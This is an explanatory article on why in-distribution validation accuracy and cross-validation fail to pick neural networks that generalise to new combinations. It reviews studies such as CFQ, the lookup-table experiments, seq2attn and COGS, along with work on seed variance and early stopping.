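# Why in-distribution validation accuracy does not ensure compositional generalisation, and what other model selection criteria have been proposed

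## What validation accuracy measures and what it leaves open

A model generalises compositionally when it correctly handles new combinations of parts that appeared separately in its training data. Similarly, a person who knows the word "purple" and knows what a kettle is can pick out a purple kettle without ever having seen one. Neural networks can sometimes do this, but two networks with the same design and the same training data can differ in how well they do it. Developers who train several networks usually keep the one with the highest validation accuracy, measured on new examples of the same kind as the training data. This can be no better than choosing at random for finding a network that handles new combinations.

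### How developers choose a network

A developer normally divides the available data into three parts. The network learns from the training set, as an optimisation procedure adjusts its weights in small steps until its outputs match the correct answers. The developer then compares candidate networks on the validation set, which holds examples that they never trained on. The test set is used only after this comparison, to give a fresh estimate of the chosen network's accuracy. A fresh estimate is needed because the developer chose the network partly for its validation score, so that score tends to be a little too high. In the standard arrangement all three parts are random samples from one distribution, so the validation set is *in-distribution*, meaning that its examples are new but of the same kind as the training data.

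When data are scarce, developers often use k-fold cross-validation. They split the data into k equal parts (folds) and train k times, each time scoring the model on a different held-out fold, so that every example is used for validation once. They then average the k scores.

Candidates differ in the settings that the developer fixes before training, such as the number of layers. They also differ in the random seed, the number that determines the network's random starting weights (its initialisation) and the shuffled order of the training data. Two runs (complete trainings) that differ only in the seed therefore produce different networks. A single run can also yield several candidates, because the developer can save the network at various moments, called checkpoints. Early stopping means ending the run once validation results stop improving and keeping the best checkpoint. Model selection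 is the choice among settings, seeds and checkpoints, and the selection criterion is the score used to choose, by default validation accuracy.

### Atoms and compounds

To test a model on new combinations, one must first define the parts and the combinations. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli et al., 2019) defines both for CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions), a dataset of about 240,000 English questions, each paired with a database query. A program generated the questions by applying rules and recorded which rules it used for each one. The *atoms* are the individual rules, and the *compounds* are pieces of the graph that shows how the rules fit together in an example. Loosely, the atoms are words and question patterns, and the compounds are combinations of them. A network might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and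 then be tested on "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?", in which only the combination is new.

A good test set, on this view, has nearly the same atoms in nearly the same proportions as the training set and very different compounds. Keysers and colleagues put a number on each half of that. If item k makes up a share $p_k$ of the training set and $q_k$ of the test set, the divergence between the two is

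$$D = 1 - \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\, q_k^{1-\alpha},$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. They use α = 0.5 for atoms and α = 0.1 for compounds. The small exponent makes it matter much more whether a compound occurs in training at all than how often it does. Cutting a compound's training share from 1% to 0.01% lowers the factor $p_k^{0.1}$ only from 0.63 to 0.40, while removing the compound altogether takes it to zero.

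They then built splits with compound divergence around 0.7 and atom divergence of at most 0.02, and trained three standard architectures on about 96,000 questions. Mean accuracy was between 97.4% and 98.5% on random splits, and between 14.9% and 18.9% on the high-divergence splits. The two ranges come from different networks, because each split has its own training set. The results still show that an architecture with near-perfect accuracy on a random split can fail on most of a compositional test split (a test set made of combinations, structures or lengths kept out of the training data).

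Developers had already used simpler methods to build compositional test splits. Google's *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2020), a blog post on the dataset, lists splits by length, by sentence pattern, and by a word that is rare in training and prominent in testing. These splits test different abilities. *Systematicity* is the ability to use known parts in new combinations, and *productivity* is the ability to handle longer or deeper structures than any in training. *Meta-Learning to Compositionally Generalize* (Conklin, Wang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates both with the sentence "The cat gives the dog a gift". Swapping the animals ("The dog gives the cat a gift") tests systematicity, and adding "and the bird a gift" at the end tests productivity.

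*Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) warns that productivity doesn't entail systematic compositionality, because some generalisation follows no rules. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) tests productivity and systematicity separately, alongside three further aspects such as robustness to synonyms, and *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) also scores the two separately. CFQ's high-divergence splits mix them somewhat, since their training questions are on average shorter than their test questions, but length explains little of the difficulty. Across splits, compound divergence accounted for 81 to 88% of the variation in accuracy, and the length ratios between training and test sets for 11 to 22%.

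### A grid of colours and shapes

An invented example shows what goes wrong when a developer selects a model by validation accuracy. A network has to name the colour and shape of an object in a picture. Four colours and four shapes make 16 pairs, and the developer withholds four of them.

| | circle | square | triangle | star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | withheld | seen | seen | seen |
| green | seen | withheld | seen | seen |
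| blue | seen | seen | withheld | seen |
| yellow | seen | seen | seen | withheld |

Every colour still occurs with three shapes and every shape with three colours, so no atom is missing. The developer trains the model on many pictures of the 12 seen pairs, with the object at varying sizes and positions, and sets aside 3,000 further pictures of the same 12 pairs for validation.

Training could produce a network that stores the 12 pairs as 12 separate categories, matches each picture to the nearest one, and outputs the two names that go with it. It could also produce a network that works out colour and shape separately and outputs both. Each scores 100% on the validation pictures. Given a red circle, however, the first network can only answer with one of its 12 pairs, and "red, circle" isn't among them. It gets every withheld pair wrong and scores 0%, while the second network scores 100%.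 (Trained networks needn't fall neatly into either type. One might separate colour from shape for some shapes only, and land somewhere in the middle.)

More validation pictures of the same 12 pairs would not help the developer distinguish these networks, and neither would cross-validation. If the developer shuffles the pictures before splitting them into folds, every fold contains all 12 pairs but no red circle.

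Nothing in the data makes the first network wrong. "Red, circle" is the right answer only because the task's designer intended colour and shape to be independent. Many real combinations are exceptions, such as "red herring", which usually doesn't mean a fish, and a training set without red circles can't rule out that red circles are an exception too.

### What a perfect score establishes

The argument doesn't depend on the grid. Let P be the distribution from which the training and validation data are drawn, and suppose a network makes no errors on m independent validation examples. If its true error rate under P were ε, the chance of this would be $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, or roughly $e^{-\varepsilon m}$, which is 5% when εm is about 3. So with 95% confidence the error rate under P is at most about 3/m, which for 3,000 examples is 0.1%.

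This bound assumes that the developer fixed the network before looking at the validation results. If the developer instead picks the best of N candidates, the bound has to hold for all of them at once, which weakens it to about ln(20N)/m. With 100 candidates and 3,000 examples, that is still only 0.25%. Validation therefore gives a good guarantee about in-distribution data even when the developer chooses among a fair number of candidates.

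Now let Q be the distribution of the compositional test split. The error rate under Q adds up the probability of every input x that the network gets wrong, and one can rewrite it in terms of P:

$$\mathrm{err}_Q = \sum_{x\ \mathrm{wrong}} Q(x) = \sum_{x\ \mathrm{wrong}} P(x)\,\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)} \;\le\; \max_x \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)} \cdot \mathrm{err}_P .$$

The error bound for P applies to Q only after it is multiplied by the largest ratio of Q's probabilities to P's. If the test set contains something that has zero probability under P, that ratio is infinite and the bound is uninformative. In the grid, red circles have probability zero under P and one quarter under Q. A perfect validation score is therefore compatible with any accuracy from 0 to 100% on the withheld pairs, however large m is. This is a worst-case result and doesn't predict failure, but the two networks in the grid do score 0%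 and 100% on those pairs.

Often the critical compounds are rare under P rather than absent, which is nearly as bad. If they make up 1 in 10,000 examples, a validation set of 3,000 contains none of them with probability $0.9999^{3000}$, or about 74%. If Q consists entirely of these compounds, the ratio of their probability under Q to that under P is 10,000. Zero errors on 3,000 examples then bounds the error under Q at 10,000 × 0.1%, or 1,000%, which is uninformative. The developer would need more than 30,000 error-free examples to get a bound below 100%, and 300,000 to bring it down to 10%. When the validation set does contain a critical compound, a network that gets it wrong typically loses a single example, or 0.03 percentage points. Ordinary variation between runs can easily hide a difference of that size.

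### Underspecification

This matters in practice only if training produces different solutions with the same validation score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that it routinely does. They call a training pipeline *underspecified* when it could return many predictors that perform about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. If the pipeline chooses among them only by that performance, they write, it will return "an arbitrarily chosen predictor" from the set.

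One of D'Amour and colleagues' introductory examples is a textbook epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate β and the time D for which a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. Values of β = 0.5 and D = 4 give a growth rate of 0.25, and so do β = 0.35 and D = 10, so both pairs fit the early data equally well. But each infected person initially infects two others on average in the first case and 3.5 in the second. The paper shows two such fits whose predicted peaks differ by orders of magnitude. Which fit the procedure finds depends on the starting value of D, just as the neural network that training produces depends on its random initialisation.

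D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar problem they call structural failure, in which the training data reward the wrong solution. One skin-lesion classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks carried real information about the diagnosis, so ignoring them would have lowered accuracy on familiar data. In an underspecified problem, the good solution is just as accurate on familiar data, but the data don't contain enough information to single it out. D'Amour and colleagues describe this as "a lack of positivity", borrowing the term for the requirement in causal inference that every relevant case has some chance of appearing in the data. The grid problem is underspecified because its two networks have the same validation accuracy. A developer could choose the good one without losing any accuracy, but would need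 some other way to recognise it.

"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports an experiment with 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on the photograph collection ImageNet with pipelines that differed only in their random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet's own validation images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. Validation accuracy gave no reliable indication of which copies did better on corrupted images, since the confidence intervals for the correlations all included zero.

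ObjectNet, another of their tests, comes closer to recombination than pixelation does, because it shows familiar kinds of object in varied settings. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers on 51% of its images on average, against 25% of the ImageNet images from the same classes. The evidence on whether validation accuracy predicts performance is less one-sided here. For ResNet-50, the rank correlation between validation accuracy and ObjectNet accuracy was 0.22, with an interval that included zero. For 30 copies of a larger network that all started from the same pretrained weights, it was 0.47, with an interval that excluded zero. Validation accuracy can therefore partly predict accuracy on unfamiliar data that overlaps enough with the validation data, but not when every candidate has the same validation score.

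### The selection gap

The cost of choosing badly needs a measure. Suppose n runs have accuracies $T_1, \dots, T_n$ on the compositional test split, and the criterion picks run c. The *selection gap* is

$$\max_i T_i - T_c .$$

The first term is the result of *oracle selection*, which means choosing the run that scores best on the test set. Oracle selection is not a usable method because it requires the test answers, but its result is the best that any criterion could achieve with the given runs.

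If all n runs score 100% on validation, validation accuracy cannot distinguish between them, so the choice is random. Taking the first run in the list is equivalent, because a run's position is unrelated to how it generalises. The expected accuracy of the chosen network is then the average of the T's. For example, if five runs have test accuracies of 20, 35, 50, 65 and 90%, a random choice gets 52% on average and the oracle gets 90%, so the expected gap is 38 points. A criterion that reliably picked the 65% run would reduce the gap by about a third, to 25 points.

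Validation accuracy can fail to identify a better model even when the scores differ slightly. In the ResNet-50 experiment, the small spread in ImageNet accuracy was about what D'Amour and colleagues would expect if errors fell at random among the 50 copies, so picking the top scorer would mostly mean picking by chance.

The gap is not directly comparable between experiments with different numbers of runs, because the best of 100 runs will usually beat the best of five. On a small test set, the oracle's figure is also partly due to luck. A gap near zero can mean that every run failed, in which case no selection criterion could have helped and the developer has to change the training.

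Networks with near-perfect accuracy on familiar combinations can do well or badly on new ones. *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2026) reports examples of both, using photorealistic synthetic images of animals against various backgrounds. The researchers made three datasets, each withholding certain pairings of one type from training: animal and background, animal and texture, or animal and animal. They trained three kinds of network from scratch on each dataset, with three seeds per kind. Mean accuracy on familiar combinations was between 99.8% and 100% in every case. On new pairings of animals it was 96 to 99.9%. It fell to between 53 and 65% on new pairings of animal and texture, and on new pairings of animal and background it was 7.9% for one kind of network and below 0.01% for the other two. An image counted as correct only if the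 network got both animals and the background right, so a network could recognise every animal and still score zero.

For the two worst kinds of network, accuracy on new backgrounds hardly differed between seeds, so choosing between runs would have made little difference. On new textures, accuracies had a spread of up to 6.6 points around the mean, so the choice of run mattered somewhat. The choice of method mattered far more. On the background dataset, Brady and colleagues also trained one kind of network further on images it had generated by recombining parts it had learned. It then reached 83.4% on new combinations and 99.9% on familiar ones. A network that scored 100.0% on familiar combinations, and so would have been chosen over the first on that measure, got 0.008% on new ones.

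Brady and colleagues attribute the success on animal pairs to the fact that the animals in those images never overlap, which makes the parts easy to separate. They also state the general difficulty formally. If two image-generating processes agree on all the familiar combinations and differ on the new ones, no one can tell from in-domain data which is the true one, so whatever makes a network generalise has to come from its design or its training. Pretraining encoders on very large image collections helped a good deal in their experiments, and networks built on these encoders did well on both new backgrounds and new textures. One plausible reason is that such collections already contain many objects in many settings, so fewer combinations are really new.

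## Cross-validation over random initialisations: 50,000 networks on lookup tables

Choosing between runs helps only if some of them succeed. In *Memorize or generalize?*, Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018) trained 50,000 copies of one small network on the same task, changing only the random factors. Most copies learned the familiar combinations. On new combinations, the average copy got about one in five right, while a few hundred got more than nine in ten. An obvious way to look for those few hundred is cross-validation over random initialisations, which means scoring each set of starting weights on held-out folds of the data and keeping the best. The paper's results make it possible to estimate how well this would have worked.

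### Composing two tables

In this task, a lookup table is an arbitrary one-to-one mapping of the eight 3-bit strings (000 to 111) onto the same set, which gives 8! = 40,320 possible tables. The tables follow no rule, so a network has to memorise each one. Liška and colleagues kept the parts this simple so that the only difficulty would be combining them. Here are three rows from two of their example tables, g and c.

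| Input | g | c |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 010 | 100 |
| 001 | 110 | 000 |
| 010 | 001 | 101 |

To apply g and then c to 000, one looks up 000 in g, which gives 010, and then looks up 010 in c, which gives 101. The network has to output both results in a row, 010101. For the input 010 the two steps give 001 and 000, so the right output is 001000. (Liška and colleagues asked for the intermediate result to make the composition more explicit. They report that their findings hold if the network outputs only the final string.)

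The network receives each problem as a string of characters, with one letter for each table in the order they are applied, followed by the input bits. Liška and colleagues generated eight random tables, which make 64 ordered pairs if a table may follow itself. For each composition they withheld two of the eight inputs, which gave 128 test items and left 384 composed items for training, alongside the 64 single-table items. Only the pairing of composition and input is new in a test item, because training covered both tables on all eight inputs and the composition on six other inputs.

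A network could get some test items right by elimination. Each composition is one-to-one, so six known answers leave only two possible final strings for the two withheld inputs. Guessing between them succeeds at most half the time and would hardly ever reach 80% over 64 compositions, so a network that scores 80% or more must be doing something better than guessing.

### The search

Liška and colleagues first checked that their network could represent a compositional solution. They used an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sequence one character at a time and carries a memory forward, with a small extra layer before the output. They designed a code for the memory that recorded which table to apply now, which to apply next, the current input, and how much of the output the network had produced. They trained the memory directly to follow this code and then trained the output layers on the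 eight single tables. The network answered 96% of all single and composed items correctly, although it had never trained on a composition of those tables. This showed that suitable weights exist, but not whether ordinary training, which supplies only inputs and correct outputs, would find them.

For the main search, each of the 50,000 networks started from random weights between −0.1 and 0.1. It trained on a million episodes (single problems with their answers) drawn from the atomic tables, then on another million drawn from both atomic and composed tasks. The second phase had 448 distinct items, so each came up roughly two thousand times. By the end, most networks had mastered all their training items.

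Mean accuracy on the 128 withheld items was 19.6%. About 2% of the networks (1,000) scored above 80%, and 0.75% (375) scored above 90%. As a baseline, Liška and colleagues trained 1,000 networks with composition codes that had no consistent relation to the underlying tables, and these averaged 4.56%. So the typical network in the search generalised to new inputs, but only a little. No network did better than chance before training, so the good networks' success came from training and not just from lucky starting weights.

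Liška and colleagues also trained 7,000 networks only on compositions, leaving out the atomic phase, in which networks practise the tables singly. Of these networks, 5.55% scored above 90%, about seven times the earlier rate, although more networks also fell to the baseline. Liška and colleagues suggest that successful networks build their own versions of the tables while learning the compositions, and make little use of what they learned in the atomic phase.

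### What cross-validation would have picked

Liška and colleagues did not run cross-validation, but a developer could do so with ten random initialisations and five folds. The developer would shuffle the familiar episodes, split them into the folds and train five networks from each initialisation, each with a different fold held out, for a total of 50 trainings. The developer would then pick the initialisation with the highest average score and train a final network from it on all the familiar data.

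Since each item recurs about two thousand times, every fold contains every item. The network has therefore already practised the validation questions, and most networks would score at or near 100% on them. Cross-validation would eliminate any network that failed to learn the familiar items, but the rest would tie, and the developer would have to pick one at random.

It's also unlikely that the ten candidates include a good network. If 0.75% of runs score above 90%, the chance that at least one of ten does so is

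$$1 - (1 - 0.0075)^{10} \approx 7\%.$$

The developer needs 398 runs for a 95% chance of at least one, because $0.9925^{398}$ is just under 0.05. At the 5.55% rate of the networks trained on compositions only, 53 runs are enough.

Even then, the tied validation scores would not help the developer find the good network. The chosen network's expected accuracy stays at 19.6% however many candidates there are, so with 398 candidates the selection gap would average around 70 points or more.

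Both rates are calculated over all runs, including any without perfect validation scores. Liška and colleagues don't report how many of the 50,000 networks failed to master the familiar items. If some did, the rate among the others would be somewhat higher than 0.75%. Even if half had failed, the rate among the rest would at most double, to 1.5%, and the developer would still need 199 runs.

### The unit that the folds hold out

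The problem here is that shuffling episodes into folds holds out repetitions of familiar items. The developer could instead hold out pairs of a composition and an input. Each composition has six familiar inputs, so the developer can put one in each of six folds. Each network then trains on five inputs per composition, and the developer validates it on the sixth, which it has never seen with that composition. The test involves the same kind of novelty.

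Folds of this kind, each containing 64 new pairs, would have separated the networks. If errors are roughly independent, the score on a fold has a standard deviation of 5 points for a network whose true accuracy on new pairs is 20%, and under 4 points for one whose true accuracy is 90%. These accuracies are 70 points apart, so the developer would almost never confuse the two networks. However, holding out a fold leaves five training examples of each composition instead of six, which might reduce the share of networks that generalise.

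The developer could use a stricter split that holds out whole compositions, so that "g, then c" never occurs in training with any input. Researchers have tried this kind of cross-validation on vision networks. In the lookup task it tests a different ability, because the network has to work out from the two letters which tables to apply.

Liška and colleagues found signs that even their best networks lack this ability. They trained 5,000 more networks with codes that were consistent but shuffled. The code "cf" might always stand for g followed by a, for example, so that the letters identified a composition without naming its tables. From this and related experiments, they conclude that the successful networks don't analyse the letters, and seem instead to treat each code as a single label for a task. That is enough to handle new inputs, because six examples of a composition reveal which table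 comes first and which comes second, and the network can apply the same two tables to the remaining inputs. But the network can't tell from an unfamiliar label which tables to apply. Liška and colleagues also report, without giving figures, that networks trained on some of the compositions did not generalise well to the others. A network selected for its 95% accuracy on withheld inputs could therefore easily perform poorly on withheld compositions.

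### Three graded tests

Korrel, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Transcoding compositionally*, measured several kinds of novelty separately on the same task. They made three test sets from eight tables, t1 to t8:

- *Held-out inputs* are two of the eight inputs of each composition that occurs in training, as in the original study.
- *Held-out compositions* are eight compositions of t1 to t6 that never occur in training.
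- *Held-out tables* are all compositions that involve t7 or t8, which the network practises only singly.

Their baseline was a standard encoder-decoder network with attention, a mechanism that weights the parts of the input differently at each step of the output. They compared it with a new design called seq2attn, and with versions of the baseline that included various combinations of seq2attn's components. Three of the results, given as mean accuracies in per cent, show that accuracy depends heavily on the test.

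| Network | Held-out inputs | Held-out compositions | Held-out tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 38.3 | 43.3 | 7.9 |
| Baseline with two components of seq2attn | 100 | 100 | 41.5 |
| Full seq2attn | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The second and third networks both score 100% on held-out inputs, and they tie again on held-out compositions, a stricter test. They differ only on the held-out tables, where one network is perfect and the other gets more than half the items wrong. A compositional validation set can therefore fail in the same way as an in-distribution one, if it is so easy that the candidates score the same.

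A developer can't assume that a network will fail the tests in the expected order either. The baseline did slightly better on new compositions than on new inputs, which doesn't fit the idea that networks treat each code as an indivisible label. The discrepancy may arise because the two studies used different networks and Korrel and colleagues presented each table name as a separate symbol.

Another variant, with three of the four components, averaged 66.67% on each of the three test sets, with a standard deviation of 47.14 points. These figures are exactly what would result if two thirds of the runs scored 100% and the rest scored 0%. With that split, the choice of run determines whether this variant succeeds or fails completely, and any one of the three test sets would be enough to identify a successful run.

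Full seq2attn needed no such choice, because all ten of its runs scored 100% on all three sets. At each step, an intermediate module picks a single input symbol, and the decoder receives only the stored vector for that symbol, without the usual summary of the whole input. The decoder therefore has to process each table name separately and has little opportunity to memorise pairs of them. This approach relies on designing a suitable network rather than choosing among trained ones, and it suits a task in which the designer knows that each symbol should be processed separately. Korrel and colleagues caution that the simplicity of the lookup task limits what it can show about harder domains.

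Korrel and colleagues also suggest a way to measure a network's tendency to learn rules without withholding any combinations. They changed the training answers for three of the eight inputs of one composition so that these answers broke the task's rules, then tracked the networks' outputs during training. The baseline learned the exceptions. Seq2attn at first applied the rule to these inputs too, giving rule-based answers for all eight inputs at some point between the fifth and fifteenth pass through the data. It memorised the exceptions only afterwards. They treat this overgeneralisation as a sign of how strongly a network favours compositional solutions. They used it to compare designs, and whether it could also rank runs of one design is an open question.

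### Whether a good initialisation stays good

Cross-validation assigns a score to an initialisation. The developer then discards the networks trained to compute that score and trains a new one from the same starting weights, so the score is useful only if those weights lead to similar results the next time.

Liška and colleagues tested this by training one of the most successful initialisations from the search, which had led to perfect generalisation, 1,000 more times. They did the same with one of the worst. The two sets of reruns had similar spreads of accuracy, and Liška and colleagues conclude that the initialisation did not affect the odds of success. The reruns differed in the random order of the tasks and of the weight updates, so they take that order to be the deciding factor.

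The test could have missed a modest effect. At a rate of 0.75%, 1,000 reruns produce seven or eight networks above 90%. If the good initialisation had doubled the odds, it would have produced about 15, and chance could account for a difference of that size. The test also covered only two initialisations. But the result does rule out an initialisation that reliably leads to a good network, which is what the developer was hoping for.

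This also undermines the improved cross-validation with folds of unseen pairs if the developer still averages over the folds. The accuracies from six training runs with one initialisation would be six separate draws from the same wide distribution. Their average would mostly reflect the training procedure's general performance, around 20%, and would not predict the accuracy of a seventh run. To benefit from the new folds, the developer has to score each trained network on its own held-out pairs and keep that network with its trained weights.

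Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, studied the same question in ordinary image classifiers by training a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, and some seeds reached more than 95%. To test whether these seeds were really better, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The best network on the first half was not above average on the second. The top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 percentage points. After correcting for the limited number of test images, Jordan estimates that true accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.033 points. On familiar data, then, the top-scoring networks had mostly done well by chance on the particular test images.

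That changes when the test data differ from the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated the true spread in their accuracy on several test sets. It was 0.034 points on ImageNet's own validation images and 0.257 points, more than seven times as large, on sketches of the same kinds of object. But a network that did well on one unfamiliar test set didn't usually do well on another. For most pairs of test sets, accuracy on one explained less than 1% of the variation on the other. The exception was a pair that both contained many sketch-like images, where it explained 14%. This agrees with the lesson from the lookup tables that a developer should choose a network by its accuracy on the kind of novelty it will face.

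### Initialisation or data order

In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) report a case where the order of the data alone seems to have determined how well networks generalised. They trained networks to judge whether two objects in a picture are identical. The networks started from fixed pretrained weights, and by the researchers' account the only random factor was how the training images were batched. One type of network, trained on abstract squiggles, had a median accuracy of 99.6% on new squiggles. On three other kinds of object, four of the five seeds reached nearly 100% in most cases, and the fifth did substantially worse. A second type, trained on handwritten characters, split three to two. In both cases the weak seeds were weak on all three unfamiliar sets, so validating on any one of those sets would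 have identified them. With only five seeds per type, though, these proportions are rough.

Data order can therefore be enough to separate good runs from bad ones, but other random factors, including initialisation, can also be enough by themselves. In Jordan's experiments on CIFAR-10, test accuracy after long training had a standard deviation of 0.160 points when all random factors varied and 0.158 when only the initialisation varied. Jordan also tried changing a single weight by 0.1% before training. Two networks that differed only in this way disagreed on 5.14% of the test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. Training is so sensitive that almost any change at the start produces the full range of outcomes.

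Language models show a similar pattern. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compares small language models that differ in initialisation, data order or both. The standard deviation of their loss, which measures how badly they predict text, was 0.0076 when only the initialisation varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. If the two factors contributed independently, their variances would add, giving a standard deviation of about 0.0105 when both varied. With five models per condition, these estimates are imprecise, and they concern familiar data. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) finds the two factors equally influential on unfamiliar data. Neither affected accuracy on familiar data, but in extreme cases changing just one of them moved accuracy on unfamiliar data by more than 90%.

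Even if data order matters as much as initialisation, an initialisation could still be good on average across data orders. Checking this requires combining the same initialisations with many data orders. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, did this with small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained the networks on statements about the relative positions of 5,175 cities, then fine-tuned them (trained them further) to compute the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. The four cities in each fine-tuning problem were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test problems mixed cities from the two groups. Across 278 seeds, accuracy on the mixed problems ranged from 7 to 50%, although the final loss in the first stage of training stayed within a 5% band. Fifteen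 of the 278 networks reached 30% accuracy or more. Two of these were among the 27 networks with the lowest first-stage loss, about as many as would be expected among 27 networks chosen at random.

Yang and Park then took ten of these seeds and paired each one's initialisation with each one's data order, making 100 combinations. Success depended on the combination of the two. A seed's original score predicted neither how its initialisation did with other orders (correlation −0.12) nor how its order did with other initialisations (0.02). The best seed's initialisation averaged 15% with the other nine orders, and its data order averaged 18% with the other nine initialisations. Two new combinations reached about 35%, each better than both of the seeds it came from.

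A trained network's quality, in contrast, persisted fairly well through fine-tuning. When Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen networks ten times each, with a different data order each time, the choice of network accounted for 74% of the variation in accuracy on mixed problems. This is a good reason to select trained networks rather than the random choices made in training them.

Some evidence suggests that an initialisation can give a small advantage. *The FID Lottery* (2026) studies image generators, scored by how closely their pictures resemble real ones, and pairs each initialisation with 15 draws of the other random factors. The rankings of the initialisations agreed across draws slightly more than expected by chance, but most initialisations ranked among the top three in one draw and among the bottom three in another. On COGS, a test of sentence interpretation, some seeds did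 consistently better than others. However, a seed can determine the data order as well as the initialisation, so the starting weights may not be the cause.

### The scale of the starting weights

All the initialisations in the lookup study came from the range −0.1 to 0.1, and Liška and colleagues limit their conclusion to that range. This limit matters because the typical size of the starting weights can determine which solution a network learns, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) later found by varying it in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*.

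Their task also chains two simple functions. Symbols 1 to 4 stand for adding 5, adding 1, subtracting 2 and subtracting 8, and the network applies two of them in turn to a number. Of the 16 ordered pairs, 14 follow these rules in training. The exception is (3, 4), which should subtract 10 in total but subtracts only 6 in the training data. The researchers withheld the reversed pair, (4, 3), from training. A network that composes the two functions will subtract 10 for (4, 3), while one that treats reversed pairs as equivalent will copy the exception and subtract 6.

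With small starting weights, networks tended to compose. With larger ones, they tended to copy the exception, and with very large weights in deep networks they did poorly even on familiar pairs. The pattern also appeared in GPT-2, a language model design. Zhang and colleagues explain it by the effort that training requires. A network with small weights has to build up its capacity gradually, and learning four single functions is the way to fit the data that takes the least effort. A network with larger weights can learn ten separate mappings, one for each unordered pair. The researchers tried nine learning rates and kept the best accuracy for each of the two solutions, so the results reflect favourable conditions, but the contrast between small and large weights was strong.

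This is consistent with the reruns, because Liška and colleagues compared random draws at the same scale, while Zhang and colleagues compared different scales, averaging over draws. A developer probably can't improve the odds by trying more random draws, but can improve them by changing the scale. Validation on familiar pairs would do little to help choose the scale, because networks of both kinds did well on those pairs, so the developer would again need withheld combinations.

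### Selection as part of training

Liška and colleagues measured generalisation only after training had ended, so their training procedure never rewarded it. Gradient descent can't easily reward generalisation, because the method needs an objective that changes smoothly with the weights, and success on unseen combinations is hard to express in that form. They therefore proposed evolutionary search, which would keep the candidates in each generation with the highest accuracy on held-out compositions, vary them and test them again.

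Given the results of their reruns, such a search could not pass on only initialisations, because the next generation would start with no advantage. It would have to pass on trained weights or changes to the network's structure. They were also interested in structure, and suggest networks that grow during training. The compositions used in the fitness score would be part of the selection process, so a fair final test would need different ones. Liška and colleagues had informally tried NEAT, a popular evolutionary algorithm, on the lookup tables, but could not get it to learn even the single tables.

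## Early stopping on COGS and PCFG: the best checkpoint comes later

With early stopping, developers use validation data to choose a checkpoint within each run, as well as to choose between runs. A poor choice of checkpoint can do just as much harm. On COGS, a standard test of compositional generalisation, networks kept improving on new combinations long after their validation scores had levelled off, so the usual stopping rule ended training well before that improvement was over.

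### Sentences and strings

In *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020), networks translate English sentences into logical forms, which are formulas that spell out who did what. "A cat smiled" becomes `cat(x_1) AND smile.agent(x_2, x_1)`, which means that x_1 is a cat and x_2 is a smiling event with x_1 as its agent. The numbers are word positions, counted from zero. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the expected formula exactly.

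Kim and Linzen generated 30,000 sentences from a grammar and used 24,000 for training, 3,000 for validation and 3,000 for an in-distribution test. They added 155 examples to the training set to introduce particular words. They also built a separate generalisation set of 21,000 sentences, with 1,000 for each of 21 kinds of novelty.

Eighteen of these kinds are *lexical*: a familiar word appears in a familiar structure where it never occurred in training. For example, the training set contains "hedgehog" only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", and the network later has to interpret "The baby liked the hedgehog". The other three kinds are *structural*, because the sentence structure is new. In one, phrases like "on the plate" modify only objects in training ("Noah ate the cake on the plate") but modify subjects in the generalisation set ("The cake on the table burned"). The other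 two nest clauses or phrases more deeply than any training sentence does.

The PCFG dataset, from *Compositionality decomposed*, uses strings of symbols in place of English. Each input lists operations to carry out, and the output is the resulting string. For `echo remove_first D K , E F`, the network should drop the first string, D K, which leaves E F, and then repeat the last symbol, which gives E F F. Each operation follows a rule that works on any string, unlike the arbitrary lookup tables.

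The PCFG dataset has about 100,000 examples. Its compositional tests include a systematicity split, which contains four pairs of adjacent operations removed from training, such as `swap` directly followed by `repeat`, and a productivity split, which contains longer sequences than those in training. A Transformer trained for 25 epochs (passes through the data), using the validation set to pick the checkpoint, averaged 92% accuracy on ordinary test examples, 72% on the systematicity split and 50% on the productivity split.

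### Why the stopping rule ends training too soon

Kim and Linzen trained a small Transformer and two kinds of LSTM on COGS, with five seeds each. They measured validation loss every 500 training steps, stopped a run after five checks in a row without improvement (a "patience" of five), and kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss. All three models scored 96 to 99% on the in-distribution test. On the generalisation set, the Transformer averaged 35% and the LSTMs 16% and 32%, with standard deviations of 6 to 8 points across seeds. Kim and Linzen concluded that high accuracy on COGS was "beyond the capacity of models that we tested".

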